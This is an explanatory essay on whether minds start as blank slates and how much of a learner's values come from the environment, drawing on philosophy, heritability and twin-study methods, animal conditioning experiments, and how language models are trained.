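# Do humans, animals and AI systems get their values mainly from their environment?

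## What does it mean to say that a mind starts as a blank slate?

The blank slate, or *tabula rasa*, is the idea that a mind starts out empty and gets all its contents from experience. The Latin phrase refers to a wax writing tablet smoothed over for reuse. Aristotle compared the intellect to a tablet with nothing yet written on it, and the Persian philosopher Ibn Sina adopted a similar view in the 11th century. The older argument was mostly about knowledge. A more recent form concerns values, the lasting priorities that guide choice across many situations, and covers animals and artificial intelligence (AI) as well as people. It holds that a baby, a rat pup and an untrained AI system all begin with no values or behaviour of their own and get them from experience.

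If minds start as blank slates, a good enough upbringing would make almost anyone good, and developers could give an AI system good values just by giving it good experience. If they don't, part of the result depends on the learner, and teachers of every kind need to know which part.

### From Locke to Pinker

The English philosopher John Locke gave the idea its modern form in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume I* (1690). He asks the reader to suppose that the mind is "white paper, void of all characters", and says that experience fills it. Experience consists of the senses, which supply ideas such as yellow, cold and sweet, and "reflection", in which the mind notices its own operations, such as doubting and willing.

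In *An essay concerning human understanding*, Locke argues against philosophers who held that God had stamped certain truths, including moral rules, on every mind. If everyone carried the rule "Parents, preserve and cherish your children" from birth, he argues, whole societies could not break it with an easy conscience, yet Greeks and Romans felt no remorse about leaving unwanted infants to die. People can also sensibly ask for a reason behind any moral rule, even the rule to treat others as they would wish to be treated, whereas nobody in their right mind asks why a thing cannot both be and not be. Locke thinks conscience is only a person's own opinion of right and wrong, which may come from "education, company, and customs of their country".

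In the same chapter, however, Locke writes that nature has given people "a desire of happiness and an aversion to misery", which he calls innate practical principles that operate in everyone at every age. He says that people find some things welcome and others unwelcome from their first sensations. Locke denies only that these inclinations amount to knowledge of a moral rule. He thinks the appetites would overturn morality if left to themselves, so laws need rewards and punishments strong enough to outweigh them. He also assumes that people are born with faculties for discovering and retaining truths. Locke's newborn therefore has abilities, likes and dislikes, but no ideas or moral beliefs.

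In the 20th century the idea passed to behaviourism, the school of psychology that studies what animals and people do rather than what they report about their inner lives. Its founder, the American psychologist John B. Watson, promised in 1924 that, given "a dozen healthy infants", he could train any one of them, picked at random, to be a doctor, a lawyer or a thief, whatever the child's talents or ancestry. His next sentence begins "I am going beyond my facts and I admit it", but people who quote the promise usually omit that sentence, as Rakos (2013) notes in *John B. Watson's 1913 "Behaviorist Manifesto"*.

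Watson came to this position late. His 1919 textbook had two chapters on unlearned behaviour, one on emotions and one on instincts. By 1924 he had given up instinct as an explanation, kept three unlearned emotions (fear, rage and love) and denied that anyone inherits talent or temperament. Rakos connects the change with the eugenics movement, which was then at its height in the United States. The movement held that heredity largely fixes behaviour and that governments should prevent people with "inferior" genes from having children. Other historians suspect that Watson, who had lost his university post, wanted money and attention, and both explanations may be right.

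B. F. Skinner, a Harvard psychologist and the best-known behaviourist after Watson, studied how the consequences of an action change the chance that an animal will repeat it. He called consequences that raise the chance reinforcers. Critics have often treated him as the purest of blank-slate theorists, but he wrote that "no reputable student of animal behavior" had ever believed that an animal comes to the laboratory as a virtual tabula rasa (*Contingencies of Reinforcement*, Chapter 7, reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation). He was answering Keller and Marian Breland, two animal trainers whose trained animals had begun to misbehave in ways that looked inborn. His *Selection by consequences* (2010 online edition) describes human behaviour as the joint product of natural selection, reinforcement and culture. He also thought that evolution had partly determined what reinforces people,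 and mentions sugar, salt and sexual contact in *Upon Further Reflection*, Chapter 5 (the Foundation's 2020 extract).

The psychologist Steven Pinker did the most to turn "blank slate" into a term of criticism, above all with the 2002 book *The Blank Slate*. In *The Blank Slate, the Noble Savage, and the Ghost in the Machine*, Pinker (1999) defined the doctrine as the belief that the human mind is infinitely plastic and gets all its structure from reinforcement and socialisation. He attributed it to Locke and illustrated it with Watson's claim about infants, but left out Watson's admission that he was going beyond his facts. This history is rough, given what Locke and Watson both conceded, but Pinker's main argument still holds because it is about learning itself. A parrot and a child can hear the same speech, but only the child extracts a vocabulary and a grammar from it, so whatever makes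 the difference must already be in the child.

Pinker also tried to explain why people hold on to the doctrine. He argued that they fear an inborn human nature would excuse discrimination or make social reform hopeless. He replied that discrimination is wrong whatever biologists discover, and that the blank slate has its own dangers, because rulers who believe in it can dismiss what people want as a product of their time and place and try to redesign them.

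Hardly anyone has defended a completely blank slate because, as the philosopher Peter Carruthers puts it, "one cannot, from nothing, learn how to learn". Empiricists, who follow Locke, accept that some learning mechanisms are unlearned. Carruthers says in *Innateness in Mind* that the real disagreement is over how many there are and what kind. Empiricists expect a few general-purpose mechanisms. Nativists, who hold that minds start with substantial built-in content or specialised learning abilities, expect many, each for a particular domain such as language, navigation or reading other people's minds. Carruthers is a nativist and spends little time on empiricist arguments, but Locke's and Skinner's own words support his description of empiricism.

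### Three claims under one name

Someone who calls the mind a blank slate may mean any of these:

- (a) Learners start without values.
- (b) The differences between learners come mainly from their environments.
- (c) A change of environment can produce almost any values.

Each of these claims needs its own kind of evidence. Studies of newborns can help show whether learners start without values. To find out where differences in values come from, researchers have to compare individuals whose genes and surroundings vary. To find out whether almost any values are possible, they would need to know what happens under unusual upbringings, including ones nobody has tried.

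A person can also accept one of these claims and reject another. Skinner had great faith in what a new environment could do, but he did not suppose that people start with nothing. *Burrhus Frederic Skinner*, a memoir from the US National Academies, says he believed that most people, given the opportunity, could make themselves into anything they wanted. In a 1979 lecture that Strapasson and Morris (2026) published in *What John B. Watson Meant to B. F. Skinner*, Skinner interpreted Watson as similarly believing that training could achieve a great deal with an organism "regardless of its genetic endowment". That reading is generous, because Watson's 1924 book also denies that people inherit different temperaments, a much bolder claim about the source of differences between people.

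Locke thought that nations differ in their moral opinions largely because of education and custom. But he also thought that everyone has a constant aversion to misery, so no upbringing could produce a person who did not mind being miserable. The environment could therefore explain most of the moral differences that travellers report even if there are some values it cannot produce.

Someone can also believe that learners start without values and doubt that their environments explain how they differ. Suppose the same strict parents raise two children who were born without values, but one has genes that make punishment hurt far more. One child might grow up to put safety first and the other to prize adventure. Their genes would have caused this difference, even though neither child was born preferring safety or adventure.

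People make the opposite mistake at least as often, concluding that if something is built into human nature, individuals or groups must differ in it by birth. Pinker answers that any page of an anatomy textbook shows a complex design that all normal human beings share. For example, genes explain why human beings grow two legs, but most people who have fewer lost a leg to accident or illness. The trait is built in, while the differences in it come mostly from the environment. This is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* separates innateness from heritability, which is the share of the differences in a trait within one population that is associated with genetic differences.

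### What a learner consists of

In Locke's account, a newborn has faculties, an inborn preference for some things over others, and a country whose customs it will absorb. The same three-part division applies to any learner. *Built-in structure* is what the learner has before experience begins. The *training signal* is what turns experience into change in the learner. The *environment* is the experience the learner receives, which comes from surroundings, upbringing and culture for animals and people, and from data, tasks and other agents for AI.

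When a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food, its genes have built a brain that can connect an action with its result, and paws that can press. The environment includes the experimenter's arrangement that each press releases a food pellet. But the pellet changes the rat's behaviour only because food satisfies a hungry rat, and that satisfaction is the training signal. If each press released a pebble instead, the rat would not learn to press.

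A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a *neural network*, a very large mathematical function built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called *weights*, adds up the results and passes on a simple transformation of the sum. The weights largely determine what the network does, and a large model has billions of them. Developers choose the network's layout (its *architecture*) and its learning rule, and typically start the weights at random values.

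*Pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, consists of predicting text. The network reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word, or strictly to every next "token", which may be a piece of a word. The training program then computes a loss, a number that measures how poor the prediction was:

loss = −ln(probability given to the word that actually came next)

If the network gives the right word a probability of 20%, the loss is about 1.6; at 80%, it is about 0.2. The program calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss. After a vast number of these steps, the network can continue a text in the style of almost any kind of writer. *Post-training* then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it further on example conversations, judgements about which of two answers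 is better, and rewards for completing tasks.

| | Rat | Child | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in structure | Body, senses and brain, as genes build them | The same, with a human brain | Architecture, initial weights and learning rule |
| Training signal | Pleasure and pain, such as the taste of food or a shock | Pleasure and pain, including comfort and distress in company | Loss in pretraining; losses or rewards in post-training |
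| Environment | Burrow or cage, food, other rats | Family, language, school, customs | Text, tasks, users, other AI systems |
| Origin of the training signal | Genes, which natural selection has shaped | Genes, which natural selection has shaped | The developers' choice |

The bottom row shows a large difference between animals and AI. Parents can decide which acts earn a sweet, but genes make sugar taste good to a child and make a burn hurt. The developers of an AI system choose its training signal themselves, and could reward the same network for courteous answers or for insulting ones. Because genes don't set this signal, developers cannot count on the system to have the likes and dislikes that a child is born with.

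The line between what a mind starts with and what it learns is not perfectly sharp. Carruthers notes that bitter tastes are aversive from the start, yet people can come to enjoy them. Experience can therefore alter an animal's training signal as well as its habits. With AI, the line depends largely on which stage of training is treated as the start. A team that begins post-training receives a network whose weights already carry the effects of an enormous amount of text, so for that team those effects are part of the starting state.

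### Values and behaviour

Values differ from single behaviours, and the environment may influence them to different degrees. For example, a rat that stops pressing a lever when the pellets stop has changed its behaviour but still wants food.

Locke illustrates how behaviour can mislead with highwaymen who keep faith with one another and then rob the next honest man they meet. Anyone who saw them only among themselves might think they loved justice, when in fact they follow a rule of convenience that holds their gang together. To test whether a behaviour reflects a value, we can change the situation and see whether the behaviour persists. The same test applies to a language model that declines a harmful request in one wording and grants it in another. Its refusal was a behaviour, but so far nobody has shown that a value was behind it.

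Skinner would have distrusted talk of priorities behind behaviour. He sums up his view as "Good things are positive reinforcers" in Chapter 6 of *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, in the Foundation's 2021 extract. But we can still distinguish priorities from habits in his terms by asking which reinforcers work on a person across many situations and which habits disappear when the arrangement that produced them ends.

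### Why "innate" is hard to define

Defining "innate" as "present at birth" leaves out some traits that are not learned and includes some that are. Adult teeth and the changes of puberty arrive years after birth, though no one learns them. A newborn can already recognise its mother's voice from hearing it in the womb.

"Innate" could also mean "reliably developing". The philosopher Paul Griffiths, whose argument Carruthers reviews, finds that this combines several ideas: that a trait develops in much the same way across many environments, that every member of the species has it, and that it evolved for a purpose. Many traits meet only one or two of these conditions. Learned knowledge can also develop reliably, since children everywhere discover that things fall when they let go of them. Griffiths would drop the word "innate" and have scientists name whichever property they mean.

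The remaining definition of "innate", "not learned", also has problems. In biology the opposite of "innate" is "acquired", and an organism can acquire something without learning it. *Innateness*, a philosophical article on the concept, gives the example of a scratch. Brain damage can also leave a patient convinced that an impostor has replaced their spouse. The patient did not learn this belief, but nobody would call it innate. The philosopher Richard Samuels tried to exclude such cases by requiring that an innate trait appear during normal development, but it is far from clear what counts as normal.

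Carruthers still settles for "unlearned" as the meaning of "innate", following another philosopher, Ritchie, who regards the odd cases as irrelevant. Disputes about innateness arise where everyone agrees that some learning takes place but not on what the learner brought to it. This is the useful sense of "innate" for asking where values come from. An unlearned trait can still change, as when people acquire a taste for bitter things.

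The idea of a blank slate is easier to apply to a machine than to a child. Developers can save a copy of a network's weights before the first training step and compare it with the network at any later point, so they can separate exactly what the network started with from what training added. A child has no comparable starting point, because its brain already responds to sounds and tastes in the womb, while genes are still guiding its development.

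## Can the share of a trait that comes from the environment be measured?

A child has no clear starting point to compare with the adult, so researchers study how much experience matters by looking at differences between people. They can estimate what share of those differences is associated with genes, and what share with surroundings, in one population at one time. "Mainly" can sensibly refer to these shares. They don't apply to individuals, so no number exists for how much of one woman's kindness came from her upbringing.

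Genes and environment work jointly, so we cannot credit some inches of a man's height to his genes and the rest to his food. The geneticist Richard Lewontin explained why in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a 1974 article that the *International Journal of Epidemiology* reprinted in 2006. If two men build a wall and both lay bricks, we can count the bricks each man laid to see who did more. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we cannot work out who did more by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick.

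### The same plants in different fields

Scientists get round this problem by asking why some people are taller than others. Lewontin accepted that this question has a numerical answer but thought that people misread it. What they usually want to know is how each genotype (an individual's set of genetic variants) would turn out in each environment. Biologists call a table or graph of this a *norm of reaction*. Here is an invented one for two varieties of a plant:

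| | Poor soil | Rich soil |
|---|---|---|
| Variety 1 | 90 cm | 150 cm |
| Variety 2 | 110 cm | 120 cm |

Variety 1 grows taller than variety 2 in rich soil but shorter in poor soil. If a farmer sows equal numbers of each variety, with half of each in rich soil and half in poor soil, the mean height is 117.5 cm and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 468.75. Variety 1 averages 120 cm and variety 2 averages 115 cm. Each is 2.5 cm from the mean, so variety accounts for 2.5² = 6.25 of the variance. Plants in rich soil average 135 cm and plants in poor soil 100 cm, so soil accounts for 17.5² = 306.25. The remaining 156.25 is *interaction*, which arises because rich soil adds 60 cm to variety 1 but only 10 cm to variety 2.

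The shares change if the farmer puts more of the plants in rich soil:

| Plants in rich soil | Total variance | Share from variety | Share from soil | Share from interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 469 | 1% | 65% | 33% |
| 90% | 323 | 48% | 34% | 17% |
| 100% | 225 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the evenly divided field, the differences in height come mainly from soil. When 90% of the plants are in rich soil, variety accounts for more of the differences than soil does, although the plants respond to soil exactly as before. Sowing only variety 1 in the evenly divided field would remove all genetic differences but raise the variance in height from 469 to 900. Lewontin used this kind of case against the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who had described environmental variance as the variance that would remain without genetic variation.

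Real organisms can behave like these plants. Lewontin plotted the survival of fruit-fly larvae of many genotypes at three temperatures, using data that Dobzhansky and Spassky published in 1944. A few genotypes survived badly at every temperature, but most responded to temperature in their own way, and many of the lines on the graph crossed. If the lines were parallel, each change of temperature would change survival by the same amount for every genotype, and we could treat the results as general facts about genes and temperature. Nobody can draw the full graph for human kindness, because that would mean raising the same genotype in many environments.

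### How twins give a percentage

Heritability is the genetic variance divided by the total variance:

heritability = V_G / V_P

In the simplest model, V_P, the variance in the phenotype (the trait as we observe it), is genetic variance plus environmental variance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* also gives a fuller equation that adds terms for interaction between genes and environment and for any tendency of certain genotypes to end up in certain environments.

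The classic way to estimate heritability in people is to compare identical twins, who have practically all their DNA in common, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the variants that differ between people. Researchers divide the variance into three shares that add up to 1:

- A is the share that goes with the added-up effects of many separate genes.
- C is the share from the shared environment, meaning influences that make people raised in the same family alike.
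- E is the share from the non-shared environment, which is everything else, including chance and measurement error.

The correlation between twins is 0 if they are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they always match. Identical twins have all of A and all of C in common, whereas fraternal twins have half of A and all of C. Writing MZ for identical (monozygotic) and DZ for fraternal (dizygotic) twins:

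rMZ = A + C

rDZ = ½A + C

Subtracting one equation from the other leaves rMZ − rDZ = ½A, so:

A = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

C = rMZ − A

E = 1 − rMZ

Garcia, Lundström and colleagues (2013), in *Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden*, used this method on 15-year-olds. One trait they measured was cooperativeness, with true-or-false statements such as "I often consider another person's feelings as much as my own". The correlation was 0.59 for 423 identical pairs and 0.40 for 408 same-sex fraternal pairs, which gives:

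A = 2(0.59 − 0.40) = 0.38

C = 0.59 − 0.38 = 0.21

E = 1 − 0.59 = 0.41

Genetic differences are associated with about 38% of the variance in these teenagers' cooperativeness scores, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 57%. The other 62%, C plus E, includes measurement error as well as environmental effects, because E contains both. The questionnaire scored 0.72 on a standard test of whether its items agree with one another, which suggests that more than a quarter of the variance in scores could be measurement error.

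C does not cover everything that parents do, either. A divorce can make siblings less alike, for instance by turning one of them into the favourite. The geneticist Sasha Gusev notes in *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* that this effect then counts towards E, even though the divorce happened to the whole family.

A includes some effects that most people would call environmental. In *How heritability misleads about race*, the philosopher Ned Block (1995) points out that if musical children get more music lessons, the number of lessons will itself be heritable. Geneticists call this *gene–environment correlation*. It can arise when people seek out surroundings that suit them, when others react to their traits, or when parents give a child both their genes and a home that reflects those genes.

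Steven Byrnes's *Heritability: Five Battles* repeats an example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks about a society that despises red-haired children. If their families neglect them and their schools discriminate against them, they may well get low IQ scores, and a twin study would count the effect as genetic.

### When the assumptions fail

The most disputed assumption behind the twin formulas is that identical twins do not have more similar environments than fraternal twins. Byrnes adds, in a qualification critics often miss, that if parents treat fraternal twins differently because one was born with a fiercer temper, this is gene–environment correlation and counts by definition toward A, the genetic share. The assumption fails if parents treat identical twins alike *because* they are identical.

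In that case A comes out too high and C too low. Suppose being treated more alike accounts for 0.05 of the Swedish identical twins' correlation of 0.59. Without it, the correlation would be 0.54, so A would be 2(0.54 − 0.40) = 0.28 and C would be 0.26. The formula doubles the 0.05 error, which adds 0.10 to A.

Some researchers have tested the assumption on twins whose parents were wrong about whether they were identical. The behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer, whom Byrnes quotes, says that these tests generally support it, though he recommends some scepticism. Gusev is more doubtful, and describes a Danish study of educational attainment by Bingley and colleagues. When they dropped the assumption, their estimate of heritability fell from 41% to 10%. But they had to assume instead that children share as much of their environment with the spouse of a parent's twin as with the twin.

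Researchers also assume that people choose partners at random. If people with similar genes tend to have children together, fraternal twins will share more than half of the relevant variants. This raises their correlation, so A comes out too low and C too high. For example, if the Swedish fraternal twins shared 60% of the variants that affect cooperativeness, A would be 0.19 / 0.4, or about 0.48. The error can also go the other way when people choose partners from similar backgrounds. Gusev cites a Norwegian study of education in which allowing for both kinds of choice reduced the heritability estimate from 50% to 44%.

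The remaining assumption is that genes and environment do not interact. Identical twins raised together share their genes and their home, so they also share any effect that depends on the combination. Fraternal twins share less of that effect, so the formula counts it as part of A. If a gene matters only in combination with something that happens to one twin, the effect makes the twins differ, and the formula counts it as part of E.

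Researchers have not settled how much genes and environment interact in shaping human behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a long-running study by the psychologists Caspi and Moffitt that found such interaction in antisocial behaviour. Byrnes mentions an adoption study of education in which parents' biological and environmental effects simply added together.

Genes can also interact with one another, which makes A too high and C too low. Fraternal twins share about half their variants but only about a quarter of the *pairs* of variants, so interactions make them less alike than the formula allows for. Persistence, another trait in the Swedish data, may be an example. Its correlations were 0.56 for identical twins and 0.11 for fraternal twins, which would make A 0.90 and C −0.34. A share of variance can't be negative, so either the assumptions failed or chance distorted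 the correlations. In the model that Garcia and colleagues fitted, C was zero and A was 0.52.

### Using the chance differences in what children inherit

Geneticists can now avoid some of these assumptions by measuring DNA directly. Full siblings share half of their variable DNA on average, but the exact amount depends on which variants each child happens to get from each parent. Visscher, Medland and colleagues (2006), in *Assumption-Free Estimation of Heritability*, found that it ranged from 37% to 62% in 4,401 pairs. This variation is almost as good as an experiment, because it has practically nothing to do with how parents treat their children. If siblings who share more DNA are also more alike in a trait, the likely cause is their genes. For pairs that share a fraction *s* of their DNA, the expected correlation is:

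r = C + s × A

*Sibling regression* estimates A from how steeply the correlation rises with *s*. If A is 0.8, pairs that share 60% of their DNA should have a correlation 0.16 higher than pairs that share 40%.

Visscher and colleagues estimated the heritability of height at 0.80, close to the figure from twin studies. Even with 3,375 sibling pairs, their confidence interval ran from 0.46 to 0.85, because most siblings share very nearly half their DNA. Kemper, Yengo and colleagues (2021), in *Phenotypic covariance across the entire spectrum of relatedness for 86 billion pairs*, used almost 20,000 sibling pairs and still got large standard errors.

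Sibling regression does not assume that identical and fraternal twins have the same kind of environment. Non-random mating can still inflate its estimates, according to *How to estimate heritability* (Barry, Walker and colleagues, 2022). The method also counts interactions between genes and the shared home as part of A, the genetic component, as a reader explains in the Astral Codex Ten post *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*.

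*Trio designs* use DNA from a mother, a father and their child. Each parent passes on only half of their DNA. The variants a mother does not pass on cannot act inside her child's body, but they can affect how she behaves and therefore the home the child grows up in. Geneticists call this *genetic nurture*.

*Genetic nurture versus genetic transmission of risk for ADHD traits*, a study of Norwegian families, shows how to separate the two routes. Researchers add up the variants associated with attention problems into a *polygenic score* for the child and each parent, then use all three scores together to predict the child's symptoms. The child's own score captures the direct effect of inherited variants, and the parents' scores capture effects that reach the child through the environment. A twin study would put most of this parental influence into C, where it would look unrelated to genes.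 But trio designs need DNA from both parents, and Barry and colleagues warn that non-random mating and interactions between genes can bias them as well.

### What a perfect estimate would leave open

Researchers who knew the heritability of cooperativeness exactly would still not know whether a new kind of upbringing could change it. The inherited disorder phenylketonuria used to cause severe intellectual disability, because people who have it cannot process phenylalanine, a component of most proteins. A diet low in phenylalanine now prevents the disability without changing the genes. Block gives another example, in which he accepts that IQ has a heritability of about 60% among white Americans, yet the average score of young Dutch men rose by 21 points between 1952 and 1982, far too quickly for genetic change to explain. Nobody knew what had caused the rise, so the environment can have a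 large effect that people do not know how to produce on purpose.

Heritability also cannot explain why everyone has a certain trait. Genes build five fingers on a human hand, but finger number, like the number of legs, has low heritability. The custom of wearing earrings, by contrast, had high heritability when only women wore them, because nearly all the variation was associated with a difference in chromosomes. If everyone were born with the same aversion to misery, as Locke believed, its heritability would be zero. Twin studies therefore cannot settle whether learners start without values.

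Heritability within groups also cannot explain why the groups differ. Block describes Lewontin's thought experiment, in which a gardener plants two handfuls of seed from the same genetically varied bag of corn, one with good nutrients and one with poor. Conditions are uniform within each plot, so height is 100% heritable in both, but the difference between the plots comes entirely from the nutrients. The stunted corn could even have the better genes for height. Similarly, the Swedish figure for cooperativeness could not explain why Swedes differed from Brazilians.

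Lewontin wanted researchers to stop estimating "useless quantities". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of biology agree that heritability has little use, though a few, such as Neven Sesardic, defend it strongly. Lewontin's objection holds for claim (c), that a change of environment can produce almost any values, because nobody can test that claim by dividing up the differences that already exist. But claim (b) is about those existing differences, so a heritability estimate is useful for assessing it, even though the estimate applies only to one population.

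### The same experiment with copies of an AI system

Block imagines a million clones of the politician Newt Gingrich growing up in very different environments. All the differences in their IQs would be environmental. AI developers can do something similar by giving different data to neural networks that start with identical weights, or the same data to networks that start with different weights.

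A fuller experiment would vary both the starting weights and the training text. A team could draw ten sets of random starting weights, assemble ten collections of text, and train one network for each of the hundred combinations, keeping the architecture, learning rule and training signal the same. It would then give every network the same choices in many situations, because a single kind answer wouldn't show that a network holds a value. The results would form a norm of reaction, and the team could divide the variance as the researcher did for the plants, but between starting weights, data and their interaction. This method needs no assumptions about twins or marriages. It also avoids anything like gene–environment correlation, unless the networks learn by acting and so influence what they experience next.

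The team would have to control for chance. Training programs usually shuffle the data, and rounding errors can differ from one run to the next even when the settings match. The team could fix the order of the data and repeat some of the combinations to see how much runs with the same settings differ. Training a hundred large models would be very expensive, so the team would probably use small ones, but large models might behave differently.

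Lewontin's warning about populations applies here too. The data would seem to matter little if the ten collections of text were nearly the same, and might seem to matter a great deal if one of them praised cruelty. The experiment could also miss most of what the built-in structure contributes. All hundred networks have the same architecture and learning rule, so anything these contribute equally to every network adds nothing to the variance, just as the genes for five fingers add nothing to differences in finger number. To detect that contribution, the team would have to vary the architecture and learning rule as well.

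## Do animals learn whatever their surroundings teach them?

Researchers can run experiments that swap baby mice between families, which they cannot do with human babies, and they can control what a young animal sees, hears and tastes. Animal experiments therefore come closer than twin studies to testing claim (c), that a change of environment can produce almost any values. But most of them measure fears, tastes and habits, and only a few concern anything as broad and lasting as a value.

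Many behaviourists expected animals to be able to learn almost anything. The learning researcher Gregory Kimble wrote in 1956 that an animal's responses "can be conditioned to any stimulus that the organism can perceive" (quoted in a Macmillan psychology textbook). In *Pavlovian* conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another, as when a dog salivates at a sound that usually comes before food. In *operant* conditioning, which Skinner studied, it learns from the consequences of its own actions. If Kimble was right, an animal's built-in structure limits what it can sense and do, and its trainer decides what it learns within those limits.

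### Animals that drifted from their training

Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner, made a living by using operant conditioning to train animals for fairs, shop displays and television commercials. By 1961 they had worked with 38 species and more than 6,000 animals. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes cases in which this training failed.

A raccoon quickly learned to pick up a coin for food, but had trouble when he also had to drop it into a metal box. He rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. When the Brelands required two coins for each reward, he spent minutes rubbing them together. The rubbing got worse with time, although it earned him no food. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank and did it eagerly for weeks. Then they began to drop the coins,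 push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and did not get enough to eat in a day.

The Brelands noticed that each species had drifted towards its natural way of handling food, and they called this pattern *instinctive drift*. Raccoons rub and wash their prey, which may help to get the shell off a crayfish, and pigs root in the ground. Laziness does not explain the drift, because the new behaviour took more effort than the old and hunger made the drift worse.

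Their evidence consists of stories from a commercial business, without control groups, and most of their training worked. In one task, chickens had to peck a plastic capsule off a slide, but about 20% of them dragged the capsules into the cage and hammered them on the floor. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) also thought that the drift looked more like Pavlovian conditioning than like learning from consequences. On this account, the pig starts to treat the coin as it treats food because the coin regularly comes before food. The pig would have learned that food follows the coin, but nobody taught it to root at things it associates with food.

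Some behaviourists thought the Brelands had deserted them. Marian Breland Bailey recalled, in remarks CattleDog Publishing has put online, that Skinner thought so too at first, "but we made up with him".

### Sweet water and noisy water

The American psychologist John Garcia came across a similar problem while studying low doses of radiation. His rats drank less in the radiation chamber, where the water came from plastic bottles, but not in their home cages, where it came from glass. Garcia suspected that the plastic gave the water a slight taste, which the rats had connected with feeling ill.

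In 1966 Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise whenever they licked it. They made some rats sick, with radiation or a lithium injection, and gave others an electric shock to the feet. Later they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been sick avoided the sweet taste much more than the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the opposite.

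Rats seem readier to blame some causes than others, depending on what has happened to them. The results can't be explained by tastes being easier to notice, because both groups would then have learned mainly about the taste. Nor can they be explained by sickness being a worse punishment, because the sick rats would then have learned more about everything. Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper. He and his colleagues then repeated the experiment using the size and taste of food pellets and got the same pattern.

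Domjan (2015) points out in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* that the famous experiment had no control groups. Perhaps a shock makes rats jumpy about all lights and noises, and sickness makes them wary of any new flavour, without the rats learning any connection. Domjan and his student Van Miller found that both effects exist but fade within hours.

In 1981, Miller and Domjan ran a stricter version of the experiment. In a single trial, each rat licked a spout that produced either a flash of light or a sweet taste, and then received either a shock or lithium, which causes sickness. The next day it received the other punishment, so every conditioned rat had experienced both. Four days later, rats almost entirely refused the taste that had come before sickness and the light that had come before a shock. Miller and Domjan detected no learning from the other two pairings, taste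 with shock and light with sickness.

Adult rats might have learned from ordinary meals that tastes go with stomach trouble, so Domjan and his colleagues tested five-day-old pups and then one-day-old pups. Pups this young cannot see or hear, so the researchers replaced the light with the feel of a cardboard floor. Pups that were made sick later avoided the taste but not the cardboard, while pups that were shocked avoided the cardboard but not the taste.

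Domjan counts fewer than a dozen studies of the full effect, many of them from his own laboratory. That is little evidence for such a well-known finding, though the results agree. Under other conditions, rats can learn to avoid a taste that comes before a shock, so their built-in structure makes this harder to learn but not impossible.

### Monkeys that learn to fear snakes but not flowers

The psychologist Martin Seligman argued that evolution has prepared animals to learn some connections quickly and others slowly or not at all, an idea called *prepared learning*. He used it to explain human phobias, such as why many people are terrified of snakes but few are terrified of electrical sockets, which are at least as likely to hurt them today. But the idea is hard to test on people, because nearly everyone has heard frightening stories about snakes.

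Rhesus monkeys that grew up in the wild fear snakes, but those that grew up in a laboratory usually do not. Susan Mineka and her colleagues found that most laboratory-reared monkeys soon became afraid of snakes if they watched a wild-reared monkey panic at one. Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, then tested whether a monkey could learn to fear anything this way.

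Researchers filmed two monkeys reacting in terror to a live snake and a very large toy one. They then edited the film so that the same monkey, making the same movements, seemed terrified of either a smaller toy snake or artificial flowers. Twenty-two laboratory monkeys each watched one of the two versions over 12 sessions. Before and after these sessions, each monkey could take a treat by reaching over the object from its assigned film, either a toy snake or flowers.

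At first both groups reached for the treat quickly. After the films, the monkeys that had seen the snake version took much longer to reach for it and showed more signs of fear, such as grimacing and clutching the cage. The monkeys that had seen the flower version reached out as quickly as before. Cook and Mineka got much the same result from 20 other monkeys with a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. The monkeys could learn about flowers. In a companion experiment, they learned about as well when flowers signalled a reward as when toy snakes did.

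The laboratory monkeys calmly reached over a snake before they saw the film, so they were not born with a fear of snakes. They seem to have been ready from the start to learn that fear. A monkey's fear of snakes depended on its experience, but an equally frightening experience did not make it fear flowers.

The groups were small, and Cook and Mineka tested the monkeys only a few days after the last film. They also had little evidence that crocodiles ever preyed on rhesus monkeys, and suggested that monkeys that fear snakes might also come to fear other reptiles. In *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, Ohman and Mineka (2001) later proposed that mammals have an evolved brain circuit for fear, centred on a region called the amygdala, that responds most readily to dangers their ancestors faced. This leaves open how genes could specify what counts as a snake.

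### Different species with the same upbringing

If surroundings determined behaviour, two species raised the same way should turn out alike. The psychologist Winthrop Kellogg thought nobody had tested this fairly with apes. In *Humanizing the ape* (1931), he objected that researchers usually began training apes too late, after the apes had picked up the habits of animals.

That year he and his wife Luella took in Gua, a seven-and-a-half-month-old chimpanzee, and raised her beside their ten-month-old son Donald. They tested the two infants for 12 hours a day, seven days a week, according to Smithsonian Magazine, and ended the experiment after nine months. Gua adapted to much of human family life and at first obeyed more spoken requests than Donald. But she never learned to speak, and Donald began to copy the bark she made for food.

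The Kelloggs concluded that Gua had behaved like a child "except when the structure of her body and brain prevented her", in the words of Time's *Science* column in 1933. This conclusion would be hard to disprove, because the exception could cover anything Gua failed to learn. A nine-month study of one chimpanzee and one child also cannot show much about lasting priorities.

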